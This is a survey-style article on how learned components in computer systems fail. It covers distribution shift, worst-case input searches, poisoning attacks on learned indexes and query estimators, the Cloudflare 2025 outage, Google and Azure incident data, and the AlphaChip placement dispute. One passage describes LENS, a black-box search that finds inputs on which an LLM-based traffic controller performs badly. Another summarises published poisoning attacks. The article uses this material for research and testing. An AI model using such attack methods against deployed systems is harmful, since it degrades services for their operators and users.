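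In *FLASH*, a 2024 conference paper, Qiu, Mao and colleagues tested FIRM, a reinforcement-learning policy that decides how much processor time and memory a cloud application gets. Without further training, its median reward fell by 36.8% on applications it had never seen and by 15.8% on updated versions of familiar ones. In over a quarter of cases, the 99th-percentile delay was at least 5.8 times FIRM's usual level. The median application used only 39% of the processor capacity it received, down from 64%, so FIRM was giving some applications too little capacity and others too much. Qiu and colleagues then added a second model that learns what distinguishes one application from another, which reduced the loss of reward on new applications from 37% to 10.5%.

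Shift sometimes does less damage. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar et al., 2025) studies a production system that places virtual machines (VMs) on servers. One of its models predicts whether a VM will use a lot of processor time, and another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. The researchers changed the relation between features and correct answers for 40% of the data. The risk of overloading a server, which forces the cloud to move VMs elsewhere, rose by only 7% when they changed the lifetime model's data and by 3% when they changed the processor model's. They concluded that the operator could retrain the processor model weekly instead of daily.

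### Searching for the worst case

The same allocator looked much less robust when Bostandoost and colleagues searched for its worst cases. Its operators had been estimating risk by replaying recorded requests. The researchers instead used an optimiser to search for the most harmful combinations of requests and prediction errors, within limits taken from production records. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, the search can assume two to four errors among ten machines, but not ten errors.

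It found scenarios with up to four times the overload risk seen in replay. After the requests were shuffled, the risk was still about 3.5 times that in replay, so the mixture of machines mattered more than their order. When the researchers kept only the machines that appeared in the real records and filled the gaps at random, the risk was still about twice as high. The records covered three weekdays, so they leave out conditions such as seasonal peaks.

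Research on traffic engineering also began with reassuring average results, and later searches found alarming ones. Traffic engineering software decides how to split the traffic between data centres over the available network paths. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) introduced DOTE, a neural network that learns to do this from past traffic. Its designers randomly raised or lowered each traffic demand by up to 35%, and on one network DOTE stayed within 3.8% of the best possible result. After four weeks without retraining, it was still within a few percent on average.

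*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) searched for bad inputs instead of sampling them. It found that a leading learned traffic-engineering system could perform six times worse than the optimum, far worse than its designers had reported. A search can find such inputs because it deliberately pushes many demands in the same harmful direction at once, which random noise rarely does.

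A later comparison of DOTE with a rival system, Symphony, suggests that the inputs that hurt DOTE's performance don't have to be artificial. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) trained DOTE on 300 consecutive traffic measurements and tested it on 100 later ones. When the researchers picked the 100 at random, DOTE kept the load on the busiest link about as low as Symphony did. When they picked the 100 that differed most from the training data, DOTE did worse than Symphony. Symphony's designers ran this test, and the second selection was bound to favor their system because it doesn't use past traffic.

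The most recent search needs no access to a model's internals. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, a tool that starts from a valid set of traffic demands and repeatedly edits it. After an edit, LENS compares the traffic the target system can carry with the most any system could carry, and it learns which edits widen the gap. It then freezes the demands most responsible for the gap and continues with the rest.

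One target, LMTE, uses a language model to split network traffic. It was more than 99.5% accurate on traffic not used in training, but LENS found demands for which the traffic it carried fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When Alizadeh and colleagues capped individual and total demand at the highest values in the training data, the shortfall was still about 15%. Teal, a learned system without a language model, had shortfalls of 64.7% without these caps and 9.4% with them. In a third test, a language model assigned jobs to 200 graphics processors. Its largest loss on the test set was 4 units of throughput, but LENS found inputs close to the training data on which it lost more than 100.

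Hand-written rules have bad cases too. One such rule, demand pinning, sends every small traffic demand along its shortest path and optimises only the large ones. Suppose 30 demands of 4 units each count as small and all have the same shortest path, with a capacity of 100. The rule sends 120 units down that path and 20 don't fit, even if a second path is empty. An engineer can find this case by reading the rule. An older tool, MetaOpt, can compute the rule's worst case and prove that it is the worst. LENS eventually reached the same figure. No such proof is available for LMTE or Teal, so the shortfalls LENS found for them are only the worst found so far.

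### Users who shape the workload

Someone can also shift a workload deliberately. LENS treats its target as a black box, as an attacker could. But LENS can change every demand in the network and see the result of each attempt, so its figures describe a very powerful attacker. A single customer controls only a few demands and sees little of what happens to the others.

An attacker who can insert records into a learned index can poison it by corrupting the data it learns from. Each inserted key moves all later keys by one position, so a few well-chosen keys can distort the pattern that the model has to fit. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2022) used this attack in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* to increase the error of a two-layer learned index up to 300-fold.

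For an index that searches within a recorded error, the number of comparisons grows much more slowly than the error. In the earlier example of a million keys, the largest error would rise from 100 positions to 30,000, but the number of comparisons would rise only from 8 to 16, still fewer than the 20 that a full binary search needs.

Attackers can do more harm to indexes that rebuild themselves as records arrive. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2024) reports attacks on one such index, ALEX. One attack made ALEX run out of memory after a few hundred insertions by triggering a mechanism that its designers had added to limit the damage in bad cases. Another slowed it by a factor of up to 1,641.

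A B-tree has no comparable weakness, because its depth grows only logarithmically with the number of keys, whichever keys a user inserts. Hash tables are also hand-written, but in 2003 Crosby and Wallach showed that an attacker could choose keys that all land in the same slot, which turns the table into a slow list. Many programming languages now mix a secret random number into the hash calculation, so an attacker who doesn't know the number can't predict where a key will land.

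Cardinality estimators that learn from past queries can be attacked through their training data, because anyone who can submit queries contributes to it. In *PACE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed crafted queries into the history of several learned estimators, without access to the models themselves. The estimators became 178 times less accurate, and the database ran queries ten times more slowly.

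PostgreSQL's hand-written estimator can be off by a factor of 200,000 even without an attacker, so large errors are not unique to poisoned models. But a user who combines correlated conditions, such as Paris and France, mostly slows down their own query, while a poisoned model can give bad estimates to everyone who shares it.

The weak points of PostgreSQL's rule are also easier to predict because they follow from the independence assumption. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* found stranger behaviour in learned estimators. One raised its estimate by 60.8% when the researchers narrowed a query's range of values, a change that cannot increase the number of matching rows. Naru, which uses random sampling, gave estimates from 0 to 5,992 for the same query, whose true count was 1,036. DeepDB broke none of the five common-sense rules that the researchers checked, so not all learned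 estimators have this problem.

In network software, the hostile party may be whoever controls conditions on the network path. In *Robustifying Network Protocols with Adversarial Examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) trained an adversary to vary these conditions so that a protocol performs badly. It worked against Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses video quality. As with demand pinning, the search also worked against a hand-written rule, in this case BBR, which controls sending speed.

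Gilad and colleagues also trained the video policy on the adversary's conditions to make it more robust. Alizadeh and colleagues propose the same for network control but have not tested it, and they want engineers to track how much average performance is lost when worst-case performance improves. Retraining protects only against cases like those the search has found.

Another defence is to ignore the model where it is known to be weak. Bostandoost and colleagues found a range of one feature where the processor model's errors led to overloaded servers, and suggest that the allocator use a cautious fixed rule there, which requires no retraining. But a customer who can influence that feature could trigger the rule on purpose and make the cloud waste capacity, much as the attack on ALEX exploited one of its protective mechanisms.

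An estimator like LiteCard, which learns as queries run, recovers quickly when the data changes, but a hostile user's queries could presumably influence it just as quickly. Weekly retraining leaves the model outdated for longer but gives engineers several days to inspect the new training data and test the new version on old queries before deploying it.

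## Failures reported from running services

Most of the shifts and attacks described so far come from experiments, where researchers know what they changed. In a running service, engineers first see a symptom, such as error pages or slow queries, and then have to find the cause.

A failure is the learned component's own if the model received the intended inputs, the surrounding software carried out its decision, and a better decision was available at the time. If the system measured a feature wrongly, or loaded a corrupt file or the wrong model version, the fault lies in the data, files or code around the model.

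A learned cache that evicts finished pieces of video will make bad evictions when viewers start replaying short clips, and the fault is in the model. If a bug marks every piece as finished, the model also evicts the wrong pieces, but the fault is in the data. The miss ratio rises in both cases. An engineer can tell them apart by replaying the logged requests through the same version of the model with corrected features and checking whether the bad evictions remain.

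Under this definition, a failure caused by distribution shift counts as a model failure, even if the people who released the model are to blame. Slides from a conference talk (Google, 2018) describe a valid, healthy model that nobody had configured for the type of traffic it would receive. Replaying that traffic would reproduce the bad decisions, because the inputs were real.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

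Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how its Bot Management module brought down much of its network, which sits between many websites and their visitors. Each request passes through a proxy, a program that applies security rules and forwards the request. Bot Management is a module of this proxy that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Customers can write rules that block requests by score.

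The module reads its list of features from a file. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. The query retrieves the names of all columns in a table, but it didn't specify which database the table was in. This caused no problems while only one database, "default", was visible to the query. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a permissions change that also made visible the underlying tables in a second database, "r0". The query then listed the columns more than once, which filled the file with duplicate features.

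The proxy reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model uses about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare's figures don't fully explain this, since doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the number of rows more than tripled, or the file normally has more rows than the model uses.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The new version crashed because it had no code to handle the error returned by the limit check, and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away real visitors. Customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

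| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two dependent services switch to the old proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files |
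| 14:30 | They send out a good file, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to identify the file, partly because the network kept recovering. At first only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on measurements from outside the network, says the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45. The engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

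Some customers bypassed Cloudflare instead of waiting longer for it to recover. X did so at about 13:40, which made its site reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

### Whether it was an AI failure

By the replay test, the model did not cause the Cloudflare failure. In the new proxy the model made no decision, and in the old one the zero scores came from a broken scoring step. Cloudflare in effect ran the test on its live service at 14:30, when it restored a good file without changing the model and the service recovered.

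Cloudflare has described the cause of the outage in different ways. In a one-line summary on its blog, Cloudflare attributed the outage to a bug in the logic that generates the feature file, while its detailed account starts with the database permissions. In May 2026 Cloudflare wrote that the trigger was "a failed rollout of our Bot Management detection machine learning classifier". All three descriptions are defensible, but someone counting AI incidents from company summaries would probably include the outage if they read the last one and leave it out if they read the first.

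The outage arguably belongs here because a model that has to keep up with attackers needs fresh features on every machine within minutes, and the bad file spread through the channel built for that purpose. But a hand-written list of bot signatures would need the same channel. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly found software vulnerability. It did not mention a model in its summary of that outage. Fast updates to a whole network are risky whatever they contain, and learned components are one reason for having them.

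An auditor who looked only at the model would have found nothing wrong, because its accuracy, its resistance to disguised bots and the reasons for its scores were the same before and during the outage. Estimating the model's decision authority from its scores alone would also have missed the worst case. At worst, the scores block every human or admit every bot, and only for customers who use the scores. The crash did more damage because it also hit services that relied on the proxy, including one that many companies use for staff logins.

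A much simpler audit would probably have caught the problem by giving the module an empty file, a file with duplicates and a file with 201 features, and checking how each version of the proxy responded. Finding the flaw in the query would have been harder, because the query was correct until someone changed a permission elsewhere. A staged rollout, in which a new file goes to a few machines first, could have contained the damage, but it would have slowed reactions to new bots.

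Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Under its new procedures, a machine rejects an update it can't read and, where possible, keeps the last good one. That would have prevented this outage, but it might not stop a file that is readable but wrong. If the file had contained 120 rows, half of them duplicates, it would have been under the limit, and the module might have loaded it and produced bad scores without causing any error pages.

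### Outages in a Google machine-learning pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) is the best-known attempt to count how often the model itself is at fault in an outage. It examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously prepares data, trains models and puts them into use. Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether its cause had to do with machine learning and, separately, by whether it had to do with distributed systems, in which many machines must work together. Most outages weren't centred on machine learning and had more to do with the number of machines involved.

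The counts come from later summaries, which differ slightly. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that the study covered 96 failures and that 60 of them had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36 (37.5%). *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The difference may come from stricter wording, since a failure can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it. On either count, about a third of the failures were specific to machine learning.

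The ordinary causes resemble those at Cloudflare. McGlohon lists incorrectly validated rollouts, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. The course notes add job scheduler errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

The boundary between the categories is unclear, so the percentages are less exact than they look. The course notes list incorrect joins as an ordinary cause but "data collection and processing problems" as specific to machine learning. Cloudflare's duplicate rows would fit in either category. The third of failures classed as specific to machine learning probably also includes some that the replay test would trace to the data, so models may have made bad decisions from good inputs in less than a third of the failures.

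There are other reasons not to apply the figure directly to schedulers or caches. It comes from one pipeline at one company, and it's a share of outages, so it doesn't measure how often they happened. It also covers only failures that someone noticed and wrote up. According to the course notes, the machine-learning share should grow as tools for running models mature and prevent more of the ordinary failures.

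Engineers can also blame a model wrongly. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes an outage at an online yarn shop, based on a real but anonymised case. Revenue falls and customers complain of strange search results. The engineers compare 100,000 recent queries with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the queries have changed. Warm weather has made people want lighter yarn, and the shop's main supplier of it has run out. Underwood classifies the cause as unrelated to machine learning. The model could not have made a better decision because the shop couldn't recommend yarn it didn't have, even though the change in queries might suggest a fault in the model.

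### Azure's reverted indexes

Microsoft's cloud database, Azure SQL Database, can create indexes without asking an administrator, measure whether queries get faster, and remove any index that makes performance worse. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier Microsoft report that the service reverted about 11% of the indexes it created because queries slowed down. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance* calls such a slowdown "unlikely", which understates a rate of about one index in nine. However, the 11% figure may be out of date, and each revert also means that the check worked.

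Adding an index can slow a query down by leading the optimiser to choose a bad plan. Suppose a query matches orders with customers, and the optimiser estimates that there will be ten orders. With the new index, each customer lookup takes 0.1 milliseconds, so the optimiser estimates one millisecond for a loop join and chooses it over a hash join that takes 200 milliseconds. If there are actually 100,000 orders, the loop join takes ten seconds. Wu and colleagues found that most of the serious slowdowns in their tests involved a slow loop join of this kind, typically because the optimiser had underestimated the number of rows.

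Microsoft's index tuner was tested on 724 queries from 14 workloads, ten of them from real customers. Total running time fell by 47%, from 5.44 to 2.88 hours, but 46 queries became significantly slower. A single customer's workload accounts for 2.14 of the 2.56 hours saved, and without it the saving is about 14%. Three of the 14 workloads became slower overall.

The row estimates behind these mistakes come from the optimiser's conventional cost model, so the Azure figure is weak evidence about trained models. Microsoft blurs this distinction by referring readers of its documentation to a blog post called "Artificial Intelligence tunes Azure SQL Database". In this study, trained models were among the proposed remedies. Researchers had built them to predict which indexes would cause slowdowns, but the models did poorly on databases they hadn't seen. Wu and colleagues got better results with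 a hand-written check for expensive loop joins.

Meta's index manager depends less on the optimiser. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026) report in *AIM* that Meta has validated it on thousands of databases behind production systems, and they offer a "no regression" guarantee for production workloads. This guarantee isn't directly comparable with Azure's 11%, because Azure counts indexes that it created and then removed.

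Administrators may see little of this. In a case described by the consultancy Virtual-DBA, Azure created an index and then reverted it. The affected queries had used 108% more resources, but the database as a whole only 3.89% more. The index had to be updated with every bulk insertion, and this extra work outweighed its benefits. Azure's reports didn't identify the query responsible, so the consultants had to find it in a separate log.

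### What incident reports leave out

None of this shows how often learned schedulers, caches or autoscalers (which add and remove servers as demand changes) cause problems in running services. Public incident reports may seldom name such components, but that is weak evidence that the components seldom cause problems.

Serious failures may be rare. Operators have given many production models, such as YouTube's eviction model, too little control for a few bad choices to cause an outage.

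But a failure can also go unreported because it only makes a service slower. A database that uses 3.89% more resources, for example, is unlikely to appear on a status page. A poor prediction usually looks like any other prediction and, unlike a crash, produces no error message. The course notes therefore describe machine-learning systems as often failing silently, and Underwood says outsiders are the first to detect many incidents because model quality is hard to monitor.

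The categories used in incident reports can also hide a model's role. In *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025) asked an audience to pick the leading cause of data centre outages from power loss, overheating, human error, fire and attacks. A quiz is weak evidence of how companies classify incidents, but the only option that might cover a bad decision by a learned scheduler is human error, if the error is attributed to whoever installed it. The people writing the report may also not know that a model was involved. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* calls machine learning an "often-invisible component" of services.

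A learned component's failures to act are the easiest to miss in incident reports. If a server goes down without a warning from Narya, Azure's failure predictor, engineers would correctly attribute the outage to a hardware fault, such as a broken disk. They would have no reason to investigate whether the model should have predicted it.

Rarity alone is unlikely to explain why so few failures are reported publicly. Google's engineers reviewed their own records and found machine-learning causes behind about a third of one pipeline's outages. Azure reverted one in nine of its automatic indexes, and none of those reverts had to involve an outage. Neither system is a learned scheduler or cache, so the evidence is indirect, but both suggest that operators' internal records contain many more failures than the public sees.

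Operators could add the missing category with fairly little effort. An incident report could state whether a learned component was involved, which version was running, and whether a replay with corrected inputs repeated the bad decision. Slowdowns may never lead to an incident report, so operators would need to find them by regularly comparing the learned component with a simpler policy.

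## Testing before deployment and the dispute over chip placement

Engineers usually test a learned component in stages, each of which takes more resources and is closer to real use than the one before. They replay recorded workloads, then simulate the system. Next they may run the new policy in shadow, where it receives live inputs and the system logs its decisions without acting on them. They then release it to a few machines, and finally compare it with the old policy on randomly chosen machines.

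### What each stage misses

Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, but a recording only shows how users behaved under the old policy. Suppose ten programs each send a request, wait for the answer, and pause for a second before sending the next one. If the old scheduler takes one second per request, each program sends a request every two seconds, and the recording contains five requests a second. If a new scheduler takes half a second, the programs would send 6.7 requests a second in live use. Replay still delivers five, a quarter less than the live load. With a slower scheduler, replay delivers too much load, because recorded requests keep arriving when real programs would have waited.

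A recording also doesn't show what would have happened under other decisions. If Azure's Narya restarted a server, engineers can't tell from the log whether the server would have failed without the restart. This is less of a problem for caches, because what people request depends only slightly on what the cache holds. An engineer can therefore work out from one recording which requests any eviction policy would have missed.

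A simulated workload can react to a policy's decisions, but only in ways the simulator's author expected. If the simulator moves virtual machines between servers without a pause, a policy trained in it learns that moves cause no delay and may move machines constantly.

Shadow running uses real inputs and the real software, so it can expose missing features, crashes and slow inference. It can't show the consequences of a series of decisions, because the shadow policy's choices aren't carried out. Suppose the shadow policy would put a new virtual machine on server 12, but the live scheduler puts it on server 7. The shadow policy then makes its next decision with server 12 still empty.

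Releasing a policy to a few machines shows some of its real consequences but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000 each day, a week-long trial on 100 machines has about a 7% chance of revealing it. On a fleet of 10,000 machines, the fault would occur about once a day. Other effects appear only when everyone uses the new policy. For example, a rule for sending network traffic more aggressively than rival rules do works well when one sender in a hundred uses it, because that sender takes capacity from the other 99. Once all 100 use it, that advantage disappears and the link may be more congested than before.

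Choosing the machines at random stops engineers from picking quiet ones for the trial. But it doesn't remove noise, such as the differences between YouTube's identical cache machines, and it doesn't stop the two groups from affecting each other.

### Running several kernel policies at once

A machine normally runs one processor scheduler at a time, so its operator does not see how another would have handled the same work. *pMVX* (Singh, Federmeyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes running several kernel policies side by side. A controller starts isolated copies of the operating system on identical virtual hardware, gives each copy a different policy, and runs the same workload on all of them in step. The controller repeats the trials and compares the results.

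Meanwhile, small BPF programs count kernel events related to the processor, memory, storage and network. pMVX scales the counts so that large and small machines doing the same kind of work have similar counts, and stores them with the results for each policy. The production machine takes the same measurements, looks up the most similar stored workload and switches to the policy that performed best on it. A minimum time between switches keeps it from switching rapidly back and forth between policies.

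The prototype chooses among Linux schedulers loaded through sched_ext. Singh and colleagues report gains of 20–30% on scheduling-sensitive workloads, such as programs that constantly exchange messages, and no change where scheduling isn't the bottleneck. The results are preliminary, and the three-page paper doesn't break them down by workload.

"Identical workloads" can also mean two things. If every copy receives the same requests at the same moments, the test has the same flaw as replay. If simulated users in each copy wait for an answer before sending another request, the test is more realistic, but a faster policy will soon handle more requests than a slower one. The second version seems more useful to operators, who want to know how the whole system will behave. Singh and colleagues list the trade-off between realism and cost as an open problem, along with scaling to clusters and rolling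 back safely.

### How Microsoft deployed a steered query optimiser

Microsoft faced similar limits when it adapted Bao's hints for its SCOPE query engine. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) reports that live experiments in systems like SCOPE are expensive and sometimes not allowed. Microsoft's system, QO-Advisor, therefore tests offline.

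SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible on/off combinations. An earlier research version, described in *Steering Query Optimizers*, tried 1,000 random combinations per job and re-ran the ten most promising. When a job slowed down, engineers could hardly tell which of the changed rules was responsible. QO-Advisor changes only one rule per job, and only for recurring jobs, which make up more than 60% of the total. It works in five steps:

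1. A model picks one rule to switch on or off, from those that can affect the job's plan (ten on average).
2. The optimiser recompiles the job. QO-Advisor drops the change if compilation fails or the estimated cost gets worse.
3. A test service runs the old and new plans outside production, using one job to represent each group of similar ones.
4. A second model predicts the change in compute time (processor plus input/output time) from how much data each plan read and wrote. The change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
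5. The optimiser applies the change the next time the job arrives.

The later checks exist because the estimated costs were unreliable. Over 40% of the jobs with the largest estimated savings took longer to run. A single test run was not enough either, because running times were noisy. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same jobs ten times without changes, running time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of them. Many changes that look good in one run therefore do so by chance, and more than 40% of the improved jobs did worse when they ran again a week later. The final check relies on the amount of data a plan reads and writes, which is much steadier.

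On a test day, 85% of the changes that passed this check saved at least 10% of compute time, and 91% saved at least some. Across 70 jobs, total compute time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. A fifth of the jobs ran slower, the worst by about 45%, and the largest increase in compute time was 15%. Random rule changes without the final check had doubled compute time in the worst case.

Based on these results, Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for the workload in November 2021. The figures come from test runs, though, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare live jobs with and without the hints. They also expect only about 5% of distinct jobs to receive a hint. If those jobs are of average size, the saving across the workload is about 0.7%.

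### Placing blocks on a chip

Microsoft's engineers tested their own system. Chip placement is the fullest attempt so far by outsiders to test someone else's learned component.

A chip designer starts with a netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. Some components are macros, which are large blocks such as memories. The rest are standard cells, which are tiny and can number in the millions. Macro placement means choosing where the macros go. A good layout has short wires, leaves room to route them, and lets signals arrive on time.

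Placement happens before the exact wire routes are known, so placement programs estimate wire length. A common method is to find the smallest rectangle that contains each group of connected pins and add its width and height. For example, pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimated length is 7.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method developed at Google in which a neural network places a chip's macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then places clusters of standard cells, and the system calculates a proxy cost. In Google's public example, this cost is the estimated wire length plus half the density plus half the congestion, each on its own scale. The network receives a higher reward for a lower cost. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours the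 method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* gave the method its current name, AlphaChip, and the company also released a trained model.

### Is the circuit right, and is it better?

If a strange-looking layout worries a customer, engineers can check separately that the circuit still computes the right function. Placement moves components without changing their connections. But later tools alter the circuit, for example by swapping gates for faster ones, so engineers use equivalence checking to test whether it still computes the same function.

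An equivalence checker tries to prove that two versions of a circuit give the same output for every input. For example, "not (A and B)" should equal "(not A) or (not B)", which a program can check by trying all four combinations of A and B. With 64 inputs there are about 18 billion billion combinations, so the checker instead joins the two outputs with a gate that gives 1 only when they differ, then searches for an input that makes the gate give 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions are equivalent. For circuits with internal memory, the checker also has to match up the stored values.

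This proof holds whether a person, a neural network or a random number generator chose the layout. It doesn't detect mistakes already in the reference version, and a separate timing analysis has to confirm that signals arrive soon enough. It also doesn't show that the layout is better than another, since equivalent circuits can differ greatly in speed and power. The dispute over AlphaChip is about that difference.

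### Who is disputing what

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues made the first full outside attempt to replicate Google's method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not published as source code, and found that older algorithms and commercial software did better. Markov combined their results with an unpublished study from inside Google, first in a 2023 preprint, *The False Dawn*, and then in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). The 2024 article alleges misconduct and argues that Google's method performs worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

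In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny any misconduct and argue that Cheng's team did not run the method as published. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, attached a warning to it in September 2023 and reviewed it again. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Cheng's team then repeated its tests with changes meant to answer each of Google's criticisms, and a journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

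None of these people is a neutral auditor. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean built AlphaChip. Kahng helped write RePlAce, a competing program. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google study and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he disclosed neither fact in the article.

### Pre-training and computing power

AlphaChip is meant to improve with practice, so Google trained it on 20 chip blocks before testing it on new ones. Cheng's team skipped this pre-training in its 2023 evaluation. Goldie and colleagues compare that to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. On Ariane, a public processor design, they report that an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one produced in six.

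Cheng and colleagues reply that Google had not released scripts for pre-training at the time, and that Google's own instructions described results without it as comparable or better. Their retest starts from the model Google released in 2024. Pre-training mattered for large designs. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model produced a usable layout. Annealing still reached a slightly lower proxy cost than the pre-trained model, 0.693 against 0.707, and took 10 hours against the model's 189. On three ordinary versions of Ariane, pre-training did not noticeably speed up learning.

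One objection about pre-training remains open. Google's researchers recommend pre-training on a company's own blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* (2024). Cheng's team pre-trained on altered copies of its test designs and got worse results than with Google's model, but altered copies of one design vary much less than a company's real designs.

The argument about computing power is similar. In 2023 Cheng's team used eight graphics processors and 26 processes to gather training experience, while Google had used 16 graphics processors and 512 processes. Goldie and colleagues add that several training runs stopped too early. The retest used 256 processes and doubled the suggested length of training, but kept eight graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues cite a later paper by Google researchers that recommends such a setup and found that extra processes only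 save time.

Their best evidence that they trained AlphaChip properly is its result on Google's own version of Ariane. Their run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 in Google's published run. Annealing reached a still lower 0.750.

### Baselines and the proxy cost

A new method can look good because it was compared with weak baselines. Markov argues that Google ran RePlAce on simplified netlists it wasn't designed for, compared AlphaChip with annealing without reporting the final chip measurements, and did not document the human designers' skill or effort. Google's six-hour figure also excludes pre-training time.

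At least one of Google's comparisons between its learned placement method and human engineers had mixed results. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* summarises a presentation on TPU v4, one of Google's AI chips. The learned method took 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer, and its wires were 3% shorter, but its layout had 23 more violations of the manufacturing rules.

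The retest covers three designs in three manufacturing technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six. For BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the oldest technology, the results were:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total signal delay beyond the limit (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
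| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

Annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human expert has the reverse. This is a problem for AlphaChip, which optimises the proxy, but it also weakens the claim that annealing is better. AlphaChip beat annealing on this timing measure in six of the nine cases.

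That count is weak evidence too, since nine flips of a fair coin give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. Timing also varies a lot between runs. Nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch on a single design gave total delays from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The commercial placer's advantage in wire length is more convincing, because the placer had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and wire length varies little between runs.

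Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of the same design. The rank correlation between proxy cost and the timing measure was 0.09, which means that in a pair of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had the better timing only about 55% of the time. For wire length, the correlation was 0.40, or about 70% of pairs. After a similar result in 2023, Goldie and colleagues replied that weak correlations are common in machine learning and that Cheng's team had left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving those out probably does lower the correlation, but the lower figure is the relevant one because an engineer chooses among the good layouts.

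Google's strongest evidence is a blind study from May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 blocks from its TPU chips by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Its layouts also ranked first more often than those made by human experts. Using final measurements avoids the problem with the proxy, but the study did not include annealing, and licences prevent Google from publishing a comparison with the commercial tools.

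Google has also used the layouts, and Goldie and colleagues count 50 across three generations of TPU. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research, which Goldie and colleagues call absurd for a project worth billions. Their objection is reasonable because the chip team would suffer from a bad layout. Use in production shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse with the same effort.

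### Access to data and code

Outsiders can't repeat the blind study because the TPU blocks are confidential. Google has released one block for testing, its version of Ariane. Madden, a placement researcher, was troubled that Google had avoided public benchmarks. Madden told Communications of the ACM that these benchmarks exist precisely because everybody has a "secret sauce".

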